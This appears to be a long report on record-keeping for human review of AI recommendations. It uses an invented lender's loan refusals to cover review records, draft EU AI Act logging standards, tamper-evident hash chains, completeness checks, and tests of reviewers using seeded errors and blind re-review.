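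More checks can catch the blanks and the contradictory dates, but checking the record alone can't establish whether it is true. If Smith enters "payslips checked" without opening the payslips, the entry looks the same as an accurate one. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues adjusting the content or timing of records, or falsifying them. This is a good reason to have the software log each document that is opened instead of asking Smith to tick a box.

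### Reason codes or free text

With reason codes, the underwriter picks from a list, such as "employment history wrong". The lender can easily count the codes, but a code doesn't record what Smith found in this file. Free text can include those details, although people often write something that fits any case.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms must explain why they restrict a user's content. Brandes examined a sample of 25 statements that platforms had submitted to a public EU database and found that 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule the platform cited. On a stricter reading, the figure was 24. A language model coded the statements and Brandes checked the coding, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but even the lower one is a large majority.

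The coding rule from that study would also work for a lender. Under that rule, text is generic if it "would be equally true of any decision of the same type" and grounds. "Documents reviewed, decision appropriate" is therefore generic, while "payslips give a start date of May 2022" is specific enough to pass.

The lender should probably ask for both a code and one sentence containing a fact from the file. If the sentence takes 30 seconds to write, 600 reviews a day need five more hours, which is most of one underwriter's productive time. Having a language model draft the sentence would save those hours but remove most of the sentence's value as evidence, because the record would contain a fluent reason whether or not Smith had thought of one.

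### Recording the underwriter's view first

The lender could also ask Smith to record a decision before seeing the model's recommendation. The record would then hold Smith's first decision, the model's output and Smith's final decision, each timestamped. This is some of the most direct evidence a firm can get that a reviewer formed their own opinion. If Smith first chose "approve" and switched after seeing the recommendation, the examiner can ask why.

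This would achieve very little in the lender's current process. Only recommended declines go to the underwriters, so Smith knows what the model recommended before opening the case. To hide it, the lender would have to mix in some recommended approvals. Reviewing 30 of these a day, at six minutes each, would take another three hours.

The method has other drawbacks. An underwriter who can change the first answer may not put much effort into it. A switch to the model's answer is also ambiguous, because the model may have pointed out something Smith had missed. And the method doesn't work for some tasks. A drug maker's quality specialist can't form a view of a draft report without reading it, but could still rate the seriousness of the deviation before seeing the AI's rating. For the lender, using the method on a mixed sample of cases seems worth the effort, but using it on all 600 declines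 does not.

### Copies or references

A review record can contain the material or point to it elsewhere. The lender should store the output in full. If each recommendation and its reasons run to 2,000 characters, a month's 12,000 outputs take up about 24 megabytes, which costs almost nothing to store.

For payslips, a reference is better than a copy, because they contain salaries, addresses and sometimes union dues, and the lender has to protect and eventually delete each extra copy. The reference must lead to a fixed version, and the lender must keep that document for as long as the record. A link to "the latest credit report" would show an examiner something that Smith never saw.

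Ojewale and colleagues take a similar approach. Their log can hold hashes and redacted summaries and point to fuller records under stricter access rules. Their demonstration software records a hash of each request and response, with an optional short preview. A hash can confirm that a stored output is the original, but nobody can read the output from it. If the lender kept the hash and deleted the fuller record, it could no longer show what the model had recommended.

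### Recording agreement as fully as disagreement

If the lender asked for a reason only when a reviewer overrode the AI, as many firms would find natural, it would have the least evidence for the decisions it was most likely to have to defend. If its underwriters changed 5% of recommendations, 30 records on a normal day would contain a reason and 570 would contain only a click. Most of the applicants who later complain would come from the 570.

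A reason for agreeing can be as specific as a reason for disagreeing. "Card balances at 94% of limits on the credit report" takes a few seconds to write and shows which fact Smith relied on. A reason that repeats the model's wording is weaker evidence, because Smith could have copied it without opening the report. Smith's record is stronger because it includes a percentage that wasn't in the output and a log entry for the report at 10:44.

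Asking reviewers for a reason every time will produce some boilerplate, especially late in the day, but even boilerplate is informative. If one underwriter enters the same sentence in 400 cases, a manager can see it and ask about it, while a record of 400 clicks would not distinguish that underwriter from any other.

### What the model's own reasons can prove

AI systems increasingly give reasons along with their answers. The stored text shows which reasons the system gave Smith, but it does not establish why the model recommended a decline. It also contains claims about the applicant that someone can check, which is how Smith found the mistake about the van buyer's job.

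How far the reasons fall short depends on the system. A simple credit model adds up points, so software can calculate exactly how many the applicant lost for high card balances. A language model generates its reasons as plausible text, like the rest of its answer, with no guarantee that they describe the process that produced the recommendation. Plausible reasons can accompany either answer, as Han's tests showed when an approval became a referral, so an examiner can't tell from the quality of the reasons what caused the decision.

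The lender can test a stated reason by changing the fact it mentions. For example, it could correct the van buyer's job history to four years and run the same model version again. The job history mattered if the recommendation changes to an approval; otherwise it was not decisive, though it may have affected the score. With a language model, the lender should run both the original and corrected applications several times, since the answer might vary even when the input doesn't change. It should store the results as a separate, dated test so that nobody mistakes them for what Smith saw in June.

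A record should keep the model's reasons and the reviewer's in separate fields. A lender's letter has to give the real reasons for its decision, and once someone has reviewed the case, the lender can support only the reviewer's reasons. If the reviewer simply accepts the model's text, the lender has a person's name on reasons that nobody has verified.

### Published designs and draft standards

There are several ready-made formats for AI systems but little for individual reviews. Ojewale and colleagues publish a short set of core fields for audit trails of language models. Every event has a number, a time, a system, an actor and a type. It also has identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment, a space for details, and codes that reveal later changes. An entry for an approval also records who decided, why, what the approval covers and any conditions.

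None of those core fields identifies a customer's case, a single output or a review, so the lender would have to put the numbers in the space for details or add its own fields. The design allows for this through "profiles", which set extra requirements for a sector. The paper's example is a rule that no deployment may be completed without an approval. The lender could write a similar rule that no refusal letter may go out without a review.

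Two standards in preparation cover logging for high-risk systems under the EU AI Act. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on how AI systems should log events. The European standard prEN 18229-1 builds on it and connects it to the Act. ("prEN" marks a draft.)

The 2025 draft of the international standard, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), sorts the triggers for a log entry into three categories: the system's operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. It gives a "user override event" as an example of an event type and allows people to create entries by hand. The log must allow people to trace connections between events, but only if this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible.

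This would help the lender less than it might expect. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, describes the oversight trigger for logging as an intervention by a user or operator. Smith's deletion is clearly an intervention, but if Smith had agreed with everything, the system might not have had to log the review. VDE's list of what the log must capture mostly covers errors and recovery from them, plus times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. It doesn't mention a reviewer's reasons.

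CEN's *prEN 18229-1* defines traceability as the "ability to trace the AI system and its history". A note explains that, for the purposes of Article 12, someone should be able to use the automatic logs to reconstruct how the system was functioning. They could then verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An authority could do all this for the lender's model without learning whether Smith had read the payslips.

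The draft also requires the provider to choose a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose and the possible harm. If the harm is irreversible, for example, the provider must arrange for the logs to last until someone can identify the harm and what caused it. It is debatable whether a wrongly refused loan is irreversible harm, since the lender can offer the loan later, but by then the applicant may have lost the van and the work that depended on it.

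The clause titled "Natural persons involved in review" is in the part on remote biometric identification, so it matches the exception in Article 12 but does not extend it to underwriters. The definition of an event is more useful because it includes an expected change that does not occur. Under that definition, a system can log a review that should have happened by noon and didn't.

Neither standard is ready to rely on. According to Zhao, ISO/IEC 24970 had been at its final-draft stage since 28 August 2026, and prEN 18229-1 was "Under Approval" on 29 September. CEN lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date for prEN 18229-1, about six months before the Act's duties begin for the uses in Annex III. It could be published sooner, because CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two bodies responsible for it, decided that some AI standards can skip the formal vote if the consultation on the draft is positive.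 Comments from the consultation would then have to wait for the next version.

Publication will not settle the legal position either. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will first check that each standard reflects the Act. A provider that follows a standard can be presumed to comply with the law only once the EU's Official Journal lists that standard. A vendor that advertises "ISO/IEC 24970 logging" today therefore offers the lender no legal protection, though the logs may be good.

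Two other drafts may prove more relevant to reviewers. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government, lists prEN 18229-3, the third part of the European series, which covers human oversight, and ISO/IEC 42105, an international guidance document on the same subject. Both were still in development in July. Until they are published, the lender has to define its own review record, and it should ask vendors whether their systems can export the number and exact text of every output.

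## Keeping the records complete, unaltered and available

Well-designed review records are useful only if the lender has one for every case, nobody has changed them, and someone can still find them when an examiner asks. These properties are called completeness, integrity and availability, and a lender can have any two without the third. For example, a month of records might be unaltered and easy to find but lack the 60 cases that matter most. Even records with all three properties don't show that the reviewer thought about the case.

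### Matching letters to reviews

Suppose the lender sent 12,000 refusal letters in one month but holds only 11,940 review records. That leaves 60 letters with no recorded review.

To find letters that have no review record, an examiner has to start from the letters and look for the review behind each one. Sampling from the review records would miss them whether the examiner checked 50 or all 11,940, because every case on that list has a record. Zhao notes that auditors separate these two tests. A test of occurrence checks that recorded events happened, and a test of completeness checks that the firm recorded every event.

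A computer can compare all 12,000 letters in seconds, so the lender has no need to sample. A random sample of 50 would probably miss the problem, because it has only about a 22% chance of including any of the 60 unreviewed letters.

The lender should match individual case numbers as well as totals. If 60 reviews were missing and a fault had saved 60 others twice, the lender would still hold 12,000 records for 12,000 letters, and the totals would agree. It should also compare in both directions. A letter without a review may be a refusal that nobody checked. An upheld decline without a letter may mean the applicant is still waiting, or someone sent the refusal another way.

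The list of letters should come from a separate system. For AI agents, Zhao recommends comparing the agent's log with a record that the agent doesn't write and that no relevant action can bypass. The lender could use its printing company's invoice or its email gateway's delivery log. If it took both lists from its case system, one fault could remove the same 60 cases from both. Even a separate list would miss a refusal given by phone.

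The lender then has to find out what happened in each of the 60 cases. Suppose 41 of the letters date from the half-hour around a database crash, 12 have review records filed under the wrong case number, and 7 have no explanation. The lender can correct the 12 links and add a dated note to each. For the other 48, the log of opened documents may show that an underwriter worked on the case, but the decision and reasons are gone. The lender can have someone review those 48 cases again, correct any letters that were wrong, and keep the list of exceptions, rather than write new records to replace the missing ones.

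The lender may also have to stop claiming that an underwriter reviews every decline. Under Zhao's rule, one confirmed exception contradicts a claim about every case, even if other records are missing. If the lender runs the comparison each morning on the previous day's 600 letters, it can ask underwriters about any gaps while they still remember the cases.

### Making changes visible

The simplest way to protect a record's integrity is append-only storage, in which people can add entries but not edit or delete them. But an administrator who controls the database can usually get around this restriction. Firms therefore also make their records tamper-evident, which lets someone detect a later change or deletion but doesn't prevent it.

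Most of them use hashes, the same short codes the lender can use to compare a letter to the approved text. SHA-256, a common method, turns a text of any length into a 64-character code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code.

A separate hash for each record is not enough, because whoever edits the record can compute a new hash to go with it. A hash chain makes this harder by including the previous record's hash in each calculation:

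hash of record *n* = H(hash of record *n* − 1, followed by the text of record *n*)

Here H is the hashing method. The first record has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value. The demonstration software from Ojewale and colleagues uses the word "GENESIS". Three of the lender's records might form this chain, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

| Record | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
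|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20416-R1: decline upheld | GENESIS | 5b2e |
| 2 | 20417-R1: decline upheld, reason 2 deleted | 5b2e | c914 |
| 3 | 20418-R1: loan approved | c914 | 70ad |

Suppose the van buyer's letter went out with both reasons by mistake, and a manager changes the text of record 2 to "decline upheld, both reasons kept" so that it matches the letter.

1. Anyone who recomputes the hash of record 2 now gets e3f8 instead of c914, so the change is visible.
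2. The manager replaces c914 with e3f8 in record 2. Record 3 still gives c914 as the previous hash, so the link between them fails.
3. The manager corrects record 3 as well, and its own hash changes from 70ad to 1d96. The chain now passes every check.

The only remaining sign of the edit is that the chain ends in 1d96 instead of 70ad. If the lender had sent 70ad to its outside auditor that evening, the auditor could detect the change, but without an outside copy nobody could. The auditor could also use the copy to detect the deletion of record 3, which would leave a shorter but valid chain ending in c914.

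*AuditWeave* tested its hash chain with 2,000 random edits, deletions, insertions and reorderings and detected all of them, as the mathematics implies. But it acknowledges that someone who controls the storage could recompute the whole chain, and it leaves the outside copy to future work.

The lender also has to decide how often to send the latest hash. If it sends the hash only at midnight, a manager has more than 13 hours to rewrite Smith's 10:49 record undetected. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) suggests that high-stakes decisions may need an outside copy for every event. Sending routine events in batches cuts the cost by a factor of 10 to 100. Sending the hash hourly would be reasonable for the lender, since each copy is only 64 characters long and contains no readable information about applicants.

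### Proving one record and its date

To check Smith's record against the outside copy of a hash chain, an examiner has to recompute the hash of every later record up to that copy, which could mean reading hundreds of other applicants' cases. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining the hashes in pairs. With four records, A to D, the lender hashes each one. It then hashes A's and B's codes together to get AB, and C's and D's to get CD. Finally, it hashes AB and CD together to get a single code called the root, which it sends to an outside party.

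To prove that record A belongs to the set, the lender gives the examiner record A, the hash of B, and CD. The examiner works out A's hash, then AB, then the root, and compares the root with the outside copy. The examiner never sees the contents of B, C or D. For a day's 600 records, the proof needs only about ten hashes.

A digital signature shows which key-holder vouched for a record. The signer uses a secret key to compute a code from the text, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the code came from that secret key and that the text hasn't changed. If the lender's server signs every record with one key, the signature identifies the server, not Smith. The people who administer the records should not have access to that key, because they could use it to sign false ones. The examiner should also get the public key by a separate route. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*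 (Beshane, 2026) describes checking software that won't trust a key just because it arrives with the signature, since a forger could supply both.

Computer clocks can be wrong, and an administrator can reset them. To get a trusted timestamp, the lender sends a hash of the record to an outside service, which adds the time and signs the two together. *Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, timestamps the Merkle root of each batch of records. If the service is a qualified provider under eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic identification and signatures, the law presumes the data is intact, so anyone who disputes this has to show otherwise.

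A timestamp proves that a record existed by a certain time, but not when someone made the decision. If one midnight timestamp covers both Smith's review and the letter, an outsider can't use it to tell which came first. To prove the order independently, the lender would have to get a timestamp for the review before it released the letter.

Some designs, including *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), also write codes to a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. The lender doesn't need a blockchain. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), which proposes a ledger of public participation in AI governance, accepts a signed log within the organisation, with periodic outside copies where appropriate. Blockchains can also be slow, and the review of published benchmarks in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) reports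 that the delay grows with the size of the network and of the records.

### Saving the record before acting on it

Computing hashes and signatures takes very little time. Waiting until the record is safely on disk takes longer. A computer may report that it has saved a record while the record is still in memory, where a crash would erase it. Beshane's system therefore returns a signed receipt showing whether the record had reached storage.

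In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a system that decides whether an AI agent may take an action and saves each decision to a hash chain before returning it. Shaw injected 13 kinds of fault, including crashes, network failures and full disks, over 70 runs with 155,946 requests. Every decision the system returned was in the chain.

For comparison, Shaw changed a setting so that the database confirmed each save before it had written the record to disk. Over five runs, crashes erased the records of seven decisions that the system had already returned. Every chain still passed verification, because the crashes removed only the newest entries and left the earlier links intact.

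Letters therefore still need to be compared with reviews, even when the chain is valid. *Agent Flight Recorder* states that completeness is not one of its goals. *Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify completeness from its log and outside checkpoints, but that can only apply to actions that passed through *Mandato*.

The table gives the measured costs. A microsecond is a millionth of a second.

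| Design | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *AuditWeave* | Add an event to a hash chain | 22 microseconds |
| Kao | Hash and sign an event | 28 microseconds |
| Beshane | Record a decision and sign a receipt without waiting for the disk | 142 microseconds; 27,193 requests a second |
| Beshane | Do the same, but wait for the disk | 16,000 microseconds; about 242 requests a second |
| Shaw | Decide whether an agent may act, and save the decision first | 58.5 decisions a second for one customer, with 99% answered within half a second |

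These results come from single machines running test workloads, so a firm's own figures would differ. But the lender's 600 reviews in an eight-hour day amount to one every 48 seconds, and an agent that takes 12,000 actions a day acts about once every 2.4 seconds. Even Shaw's system could handle more than 100 times that rate, so the lender would gain nothing useful by confirming a review before the record was safe.

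Speed matters more for logs that record each request programs make to the operating system. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) tested several logging systems under heavy load. The existing systems lost between 31% and 98% of their entries, while their own system, Nitro, lost almost none. A firm that relies on such logs should test them at the load it expects on its busiest day.

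The lender also needs to decide what happens when it can't save a record. A system that "fails closed" doesn't act until it can save the record, while one that "fails open" acts anyway and leaves a gap marker, a note that the action ran without a recorded decision. Refusal letters should fail closed, because an hour's delay does little harm. A fraud model that blocks suspicious payments might have to fail open, because the money could be gone before the database recovers. Shaw's product fails open unless the customer changes the setting, so the lender should check the default on anything it buys.

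A saved decision doesn't prove that the action followed. In Shaw's tests, 287 requests left a record although the system never answered them, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the two-second deadline. This is another reason for the lender to look for reviews with no matching letter, as well as letters with no matching review.

Receipts would also help the lender explain gaps like the 60 missing records. The letter system could require a receipt from the record store before releasing each letter, and then keep the receipt. If a review record later disappeared, the receipt would show that the lender had once held it, so the lender could tell a lost record from a review that never took place. Beshane's receipts cover only one computer's storage, so they don't protect against a destroyed disk. A firm that controls the signing key could also maintain two versions of its history unless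 outsiders compare them.

### Finding the records years later

Retention periods vary by industry and can reach ten years, during which the lender will probably replace its case system and many of its staff. The lender therefore needs a second copy of the records in another location, the keys to any encrypted files, and software that can open old formats. It can test whether the records are still retrievable by picking ten letters from two years ago and asking someone outside the lending team to produce the full trail for each. It can then use the stored hashes to check whether the recovered files match the originals.

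The lender has to stop routine deletion of records it may need in a lawsuit or investigation, and the instruction to preserve them is called a legal hold. If the lender deletes its files after 25 months and the van buyer's solicitor writes in month 24, the hold should cover the review record, the stored output, the payslips, the credit report, the letter and the relevant logs, including any that a supplier holds. The deletion software has to check for holds before it removes anything, because an email asking staff to keep a file won't stop an automatic process. The lender should also record who placed the hold, and review it regularly so that it doesn't keep thousands of files long after the dispute has ended.

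The lender should take similar care with retired models. If it keeps version 4.2 of its own credit model, with the settings and software needed to run it, it can still test the model's reasons in a later dispute. With a rented language model, the supplier decides when to switch off the old version. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), from a group of industry members and regulators, record a concern that firms have little control over suppliers' model changes, which often come at short notice. The lender should ask for notice of a retirement so that it can run any tests for open disputes first. Once the model is switched off, the lender will have only the stored outputs and its earlier test results.

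### Logs that a supplier holds

Many firms now depend on suppliers for their most important AI systems. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed 196 firms for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems, compared with 33% in 2024. Among the systems that firms rated as highly material, the share rose from 35% to 53%. The regulators caution against comparing the surveys directly because the respondents and scope differed.

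Some third-party systems run on the customer's own computers, so the supplier doesn't always hold the logs. But 34% of respondents named limited transparency into external systems as a constraint on using them. Firms may not be monitoring AI closely either. Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring. *AI gains ground in third-party due diligence as vendor AI oversight trails* (Jaeger, 2026) reports that, in a separate survey, only 38% of organisations track how their third parties use or govern AI.

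The lender can reduce its dependence by storing each output as it arrives, along with the input it sent. It won't be able to capture everything this way. The supplier may add hidden instructions, filter the answer or change the model behind the same product name. The contract should therefore cover at least:

- the exact model version behind each output
- how long the supplier keeps its logs, and how quickly it will produce them
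- preservation of the logs during a legal hold
- notice before the supplier changes or retires a model
- a usable copy of the logs if the contract ends or the supplier fails

Supplier logs also have an advantage as evidence because the lender didn't write them. If the supplier bills for 12,300 recommendations and the lender has stored only 12,000, the lender should find out what happened to the other 300. They might be harmless retries after network errors, or an underwriting team might have been using the model outside the case system.

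### Limits on what the lender should keep

Data protection law requires firms to hold no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. These limits apply to logs, because logging personal data is itself processing under the GDPR, as *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) points out. In 2022 the Belgian regulator reprimanded an organisation whose logs contained excessive information about people's requests for erasure. The paper recommends leaving deleted data out of logs, storing only what is essential and setting an expiry date.

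The van buyer might ask the lender to erase everything. The right to erasure has exceptions, including for data the lender must keep by law or needs for legal claims, so the lender could keep the review record until its retention period ends. It would need another reason to keep the buyer's details on a marketing list or to keep a spare copy of the payslips.

Deleting a record from a hash chain when the period ends would normally break the chain. The lender can avoid this by putting only the record's hash in the chain and storing the text elsewhere, where it can be deleted without affecting the chain. *Federated Sovereign Transport Protocol (FSTP)* (2026) proposes this separation but leaves open whether a particular system using it would fully comply with the GDPR.

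People can guess short texts from their hashes. If the text is either "approved" or "declined", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. The lender should add a long random number to each text before hashing it, and delete the number along with the text.

The lender could also encrypt each applicant's records with a separate key. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts event contents by default and lets the operator disclose them one at a time. Destroying an applicant's key would make every copy of their records unreadable, including backups that are hard to edit. A regulator might not accept this as erasure, though, since the encrypted data would still exist and the lender would have to prove that no copy of the key survives.

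Encryption doesn't hide the size of a record. Kao warns that the size of an unusually large medical record may reveal that it contains scans or long clinical notes, and proposes fixed-size evidence entries. The leak matters less for the lender, but an outsider could guess that its longest review records concern disputed cases.

The records also contain personal data about the underwriters, such as how long Smith spent on each case, which documents Smith opened and how often Smith disagreed with the model. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* warns that signatures can expose signers to privacy risks and coercion, and allows them to use pseudonyms. A regulated firm can't make its reviewers fully anonymous, because an examiner may need to know who made a decision and whether they had the authority. But most people who handle a file don't need the underwriter's name.

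| Material | Workable compromise |
|---|---|
| AI output and review record | Keep both in full until the longest required period ends, then delete them together unless a legal hold applies |
| Payslips and credit report | Keep one fixed copy with tighter access, and put its reference and hash in the review record |
| Hash chain | Keep it after deleting the records, but delete the random numbers |
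| Reviewer's identity | Put a staff number in the working file and the name in a restricted list, unless a rule requires the name on the record |
| Review times and documents opened | Keep them with the review record, but show managers team totals unless they are testing reviews or investigating a case |
| Keystrokes, webcam images and continuous screen recordings | Don't collect them |

The lender should tell its underwriters what it records and how it will use the data. If it also uses the timings to rank staff or set bonuses, the records will become less reliable as evidence, because an underwriter who wants to look thorough can leave the payslips open on the screen for five minutes without reading them.

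## Testing whether reviewers exercised judgement

A single review record can't show how carefully an underwriter considered the case, but the lender can look for patterns across thousands of cases and run tests in which it already knows the right answer.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking oversight under the EU AI Act. The first is for an auditor to work through a checklist, confirming, for example, that reviewers have been trained and that a stop button exists. This is cheap, but a firm could pass while its reviewers missed most errors. The second is to watch reviewers at work and count how many bad outputs they catch. This gives much better evidence, but it requires people who know how to run such studies, and the results from one workplace may not apply to another. The invented lender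 has enough similar cases to test its own reviewers this way.

A seeded error is a deliberately wrong AI output that a firm places among real cases to see whether reviewers catch it. In a blind re-review, a second person decides a case without seeing the AI output or the first reviewer's decision.

| Measure | What it measures | How it misleads | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | How often reviewers reject or change an output | It depends on how often the AI is wrong | Make trivial edits |
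| Review time | How long a case was open | A phone call looks like careful reading | Leave the case open |
| Documents opened | Whether the reviewer could have seen the evidence | Opening a document isn't reading it | Click through everything |
| Repeated reasons | How often reviewers enter the same text | Many cases really do have the same reason | Have a language model reword the text |
| Seeded errors | The share of planted mistakes that reviewers catch | Planted mistakes may be easier to catch than real ones | Learn to recognise them, or warn colleagues |
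| Blind re-review | How often a second person reaches a different answer | The second person may be wrong | Pick easy cases for the sample |

### What a low override rate can mean

An override rate can't show whether reviewers exercised judgement unless the lender also knows how often the model is wrong. In one month, the invented lender's underwriters overrode the model in 48 of 12,000 reviews, or 0.4%, which might lead an examiner to suspect them of approving everything. If the model was wrong in only 48 cases, they may have caught every mistake, but if it was wrong in 600, they missed at least 552.

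Some AI systems are rarely wrong. In a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI help, and the AI was wrong in 120 of them, or 2.3%. In 100 typical cases, a pathologist who corrected every mistake would have overridden the AI about twice, while one who never looked at a slide would not have overridden it at all.

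According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO, the UK regulator, wanted firms to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the AI and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. Routine agreement therefore did not prove that a review was bad, but it was a reason to look for other evidence.

A high override rate is no more reassuring. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, cites several studies in which people often overrode the AI's recommendations. In one study of sentencing, the offender's race, age, marital status and employment predicted whether judges departed from the algorithm's advice, which suggests that some departures reflected bias. In experiments by the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025), a "fair" AI did not eliminate the effect of people's biases. The lender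 should check whether its overrides were correct and which applicants benefited from them.

A target would make the override rate even less useful. If managers asked for 2%, underwriters could reach it by rewording a few letters. Targets for speed have the opposite effect, and Gaube and colleagues warn that they can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly.

### Poland's job centres

The best-known example of a low override rate comes from Poland. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* reports that every public job centre there had to use a computerised profiling system between 2014 and 2019. The system sorted unemployed people into groups with different access to support. Clerks could override the result, but AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites early statistics suggesting that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases.

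That figure would have been reasonable if the system had been right 99% of the time, but there are good reasons to doubt that it was. A statistical analysis, *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* (2021) ("Do algorithms mislead?"), concluded that the system failed basic methodological standards in its data quality and in its choice and use of a statistical model. The analysis doesn't establish how many people the system put in the wrong group, so nobody can calculate what share of its mistakes the clerks caught. AlgorithmWatch reports that most staff lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared repercussions from their supervisors.

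The clerks' fear is common. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, notes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that people may avoid overriding a system in case it turns out to have been right. An underwriter who upholds a wrong decline can blame the model, but one who approves a loan against its advice will have to explain any default alone. A low override rate can therefore hide mistakes that reviewers noticed and let through.

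### Time, documents and reasons

Review time is most useful for finding reviews that were too short to be real. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied debt cases in Los Angeles in which a creditor asks to win because the defendant hasn't responded. The court's attorneys spend an average of four minutes on each case and have to check more than a dozen requirements. The case files in the study averaged about 55 pages, which leaves around four seconds a page. Nobody could read the whole file in that time. (Patients suing US health insurers make a similar argument about doctors' alleged review times.)

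But a shorter review isn't always a worse one. Worledge and colleagues also ran an experiment in which some participants had an AI assistant that quoted the relevant passages from the file. Those participants checked each requirement about 26% faster than the others and were more accurate. If the lender introduced such a tool, review times would fall for a good reason.

If the lender announces a minimum review time, it should expect underwriters to meet it. For example, if it flags every review under three minutes and the next month has hundreds of reviews that last between 3:00 and 3:10, the underwriters have probably learned to wait until three minutes have passed.

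The log of opened documents is better evidence that a review failed than that it succeeded, because an underwriter who opened the van buyer's payslips might still have missed the mistake about the job. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), catching errors depended heavily on looking in the right place. A language model reviewed drafts that might contain one wrong financial figure, and it could look up a limited number of lines in the company's accounts. It caught a third of the errors with one lookup and all of them with nine. The experiment doesn't show how well people would do, and they can look straight at a wrong figure without noticing it.

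To assess repeated reasons, the lender needs to compare them with the files. A manager could pick 50 reasons at random and check whether the facts in each one appear in the credit report or payslips. This also catches reasons that a language model has reworded, unless the model took its facts from the file.

The lender already stores the data for these three measures, so calculating them takes little extra work. They are a good way to choose which reviews to investigate, but the lender needs the other two tests to measure how many mistakes its underwriters catch.

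### Planting errors

Airports have long used seeded errors to test security officers. A system called threat image projection adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, and the airport records whether the officer spots it. At many airports, officers who spot too few of these pictures must retrain and pass a test before they go back to screening.

Officers can tell that some of the test images are fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 officers at a European airport to rate how realistic 600 of them were. Officers at the airport normally caught 88% of the planted items, but 34% of the images had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through another object, or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the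 system had added the weapon to loose items in a tray and 8% when it had added it to a bag. An officer who learns to spot the flaws will score well without getting better at finding real weapons. The researchers still think the system serves its purpose, because officers found about two-thirds of the images realistic.

The lender could make its seeds from closed applications. It would change the name and address, attach a wrong recommendation or a false reason, and put the case in the ordinary queue. No real applicant would be waiting for the decision, but the letter system would have to block the letter whatever the underwriter decided. The lender should exclude seeds from its override rate and from the data used to refit the model, and hide the list of seeds from the underwriters.

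The seeds should vary in difficulty. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which tests AI systems that review scientific papers, plants subtle, clear and blatant errors and reports the share of each paper's planted errors that the systems catch. It also includes a clean copy of each paper to count false alarms. The lender's test likewise needs correct outputs, because an underwriter who overrode everything would catch every seed. The paper warns that its planted errors may still not match the mix that occurs naturally.

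Regulators suggest tests of reviewers' judgement but don't require them. ICO's *Human review* lists "mystery shopping", in which a firm gives reviewers deliberately misleading information, as an option to consider. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, suggests regularly planting anomalies, as long as they don't harm anyone or make the operators' work worse. It also suggests measuring how accurately and quickly operators respond.

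The lender should be careful about judging individual underwriters on the results. If it spreads 60 seeds among twelve of them, each gets five. An underwriter who catches 70% of seeds in the long run has about a one-in-six chance of catching all five, and about the same chance of catching two or fewer.

### Deciding cases again

Blind re-review measures naturally occurring mistakes, so nobody has to invent realistic ones. Worledge and colleagues used a similar method to audit 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had ruled for the creditor. Three law students checked each case independently against written guidelines, and the majority view on each requirement counted as the right answer. By that standard, 4% of the cases had defects so serious that the court should have refused the request. In another 10% it should have reduced the amount, and 32% contained errors that the creditor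 should have corrected first.

In one study, a court had refused hardly any requests. In a random sample of 92, it rejected none on the requirements the researchers checked, although they found six that it should have rejected. Court staff had reviewed these cases manually, so reviewers can approve nearly everything even when no AI is involved.

Re-reviewers disagree with one another too. In the court study, pairs of students agreed on between 88% and 100% of cases, depending on the requirement. If a lender used only one re-reviewer, it would count some differences of opinion as errors. It should instead have two people decide each case and a third settle disagreements. Someone outside the underwriting team should draw the sample at random. The lender would also have to mix in some recommended approvals, as it would when asking underwriters to judge first.

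The re-review takes a lot of time. If two people each spend 12 minutes per case on 400 cases, the total is 160 hours, not counting the extra approvals and the disagreements. That adds about 13% to the 1,200 hours a month the underwriters spend on their own reviews, at six minutes per review.

### The lender's month

The lender ran both tests in the month with 48 overrides. It counted an AI recommendation as wrong if the decision or one of the reasons needed changing, because correcting either is an override.

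| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Overrides in real cases | 48 of 12,000 (0.4%) |
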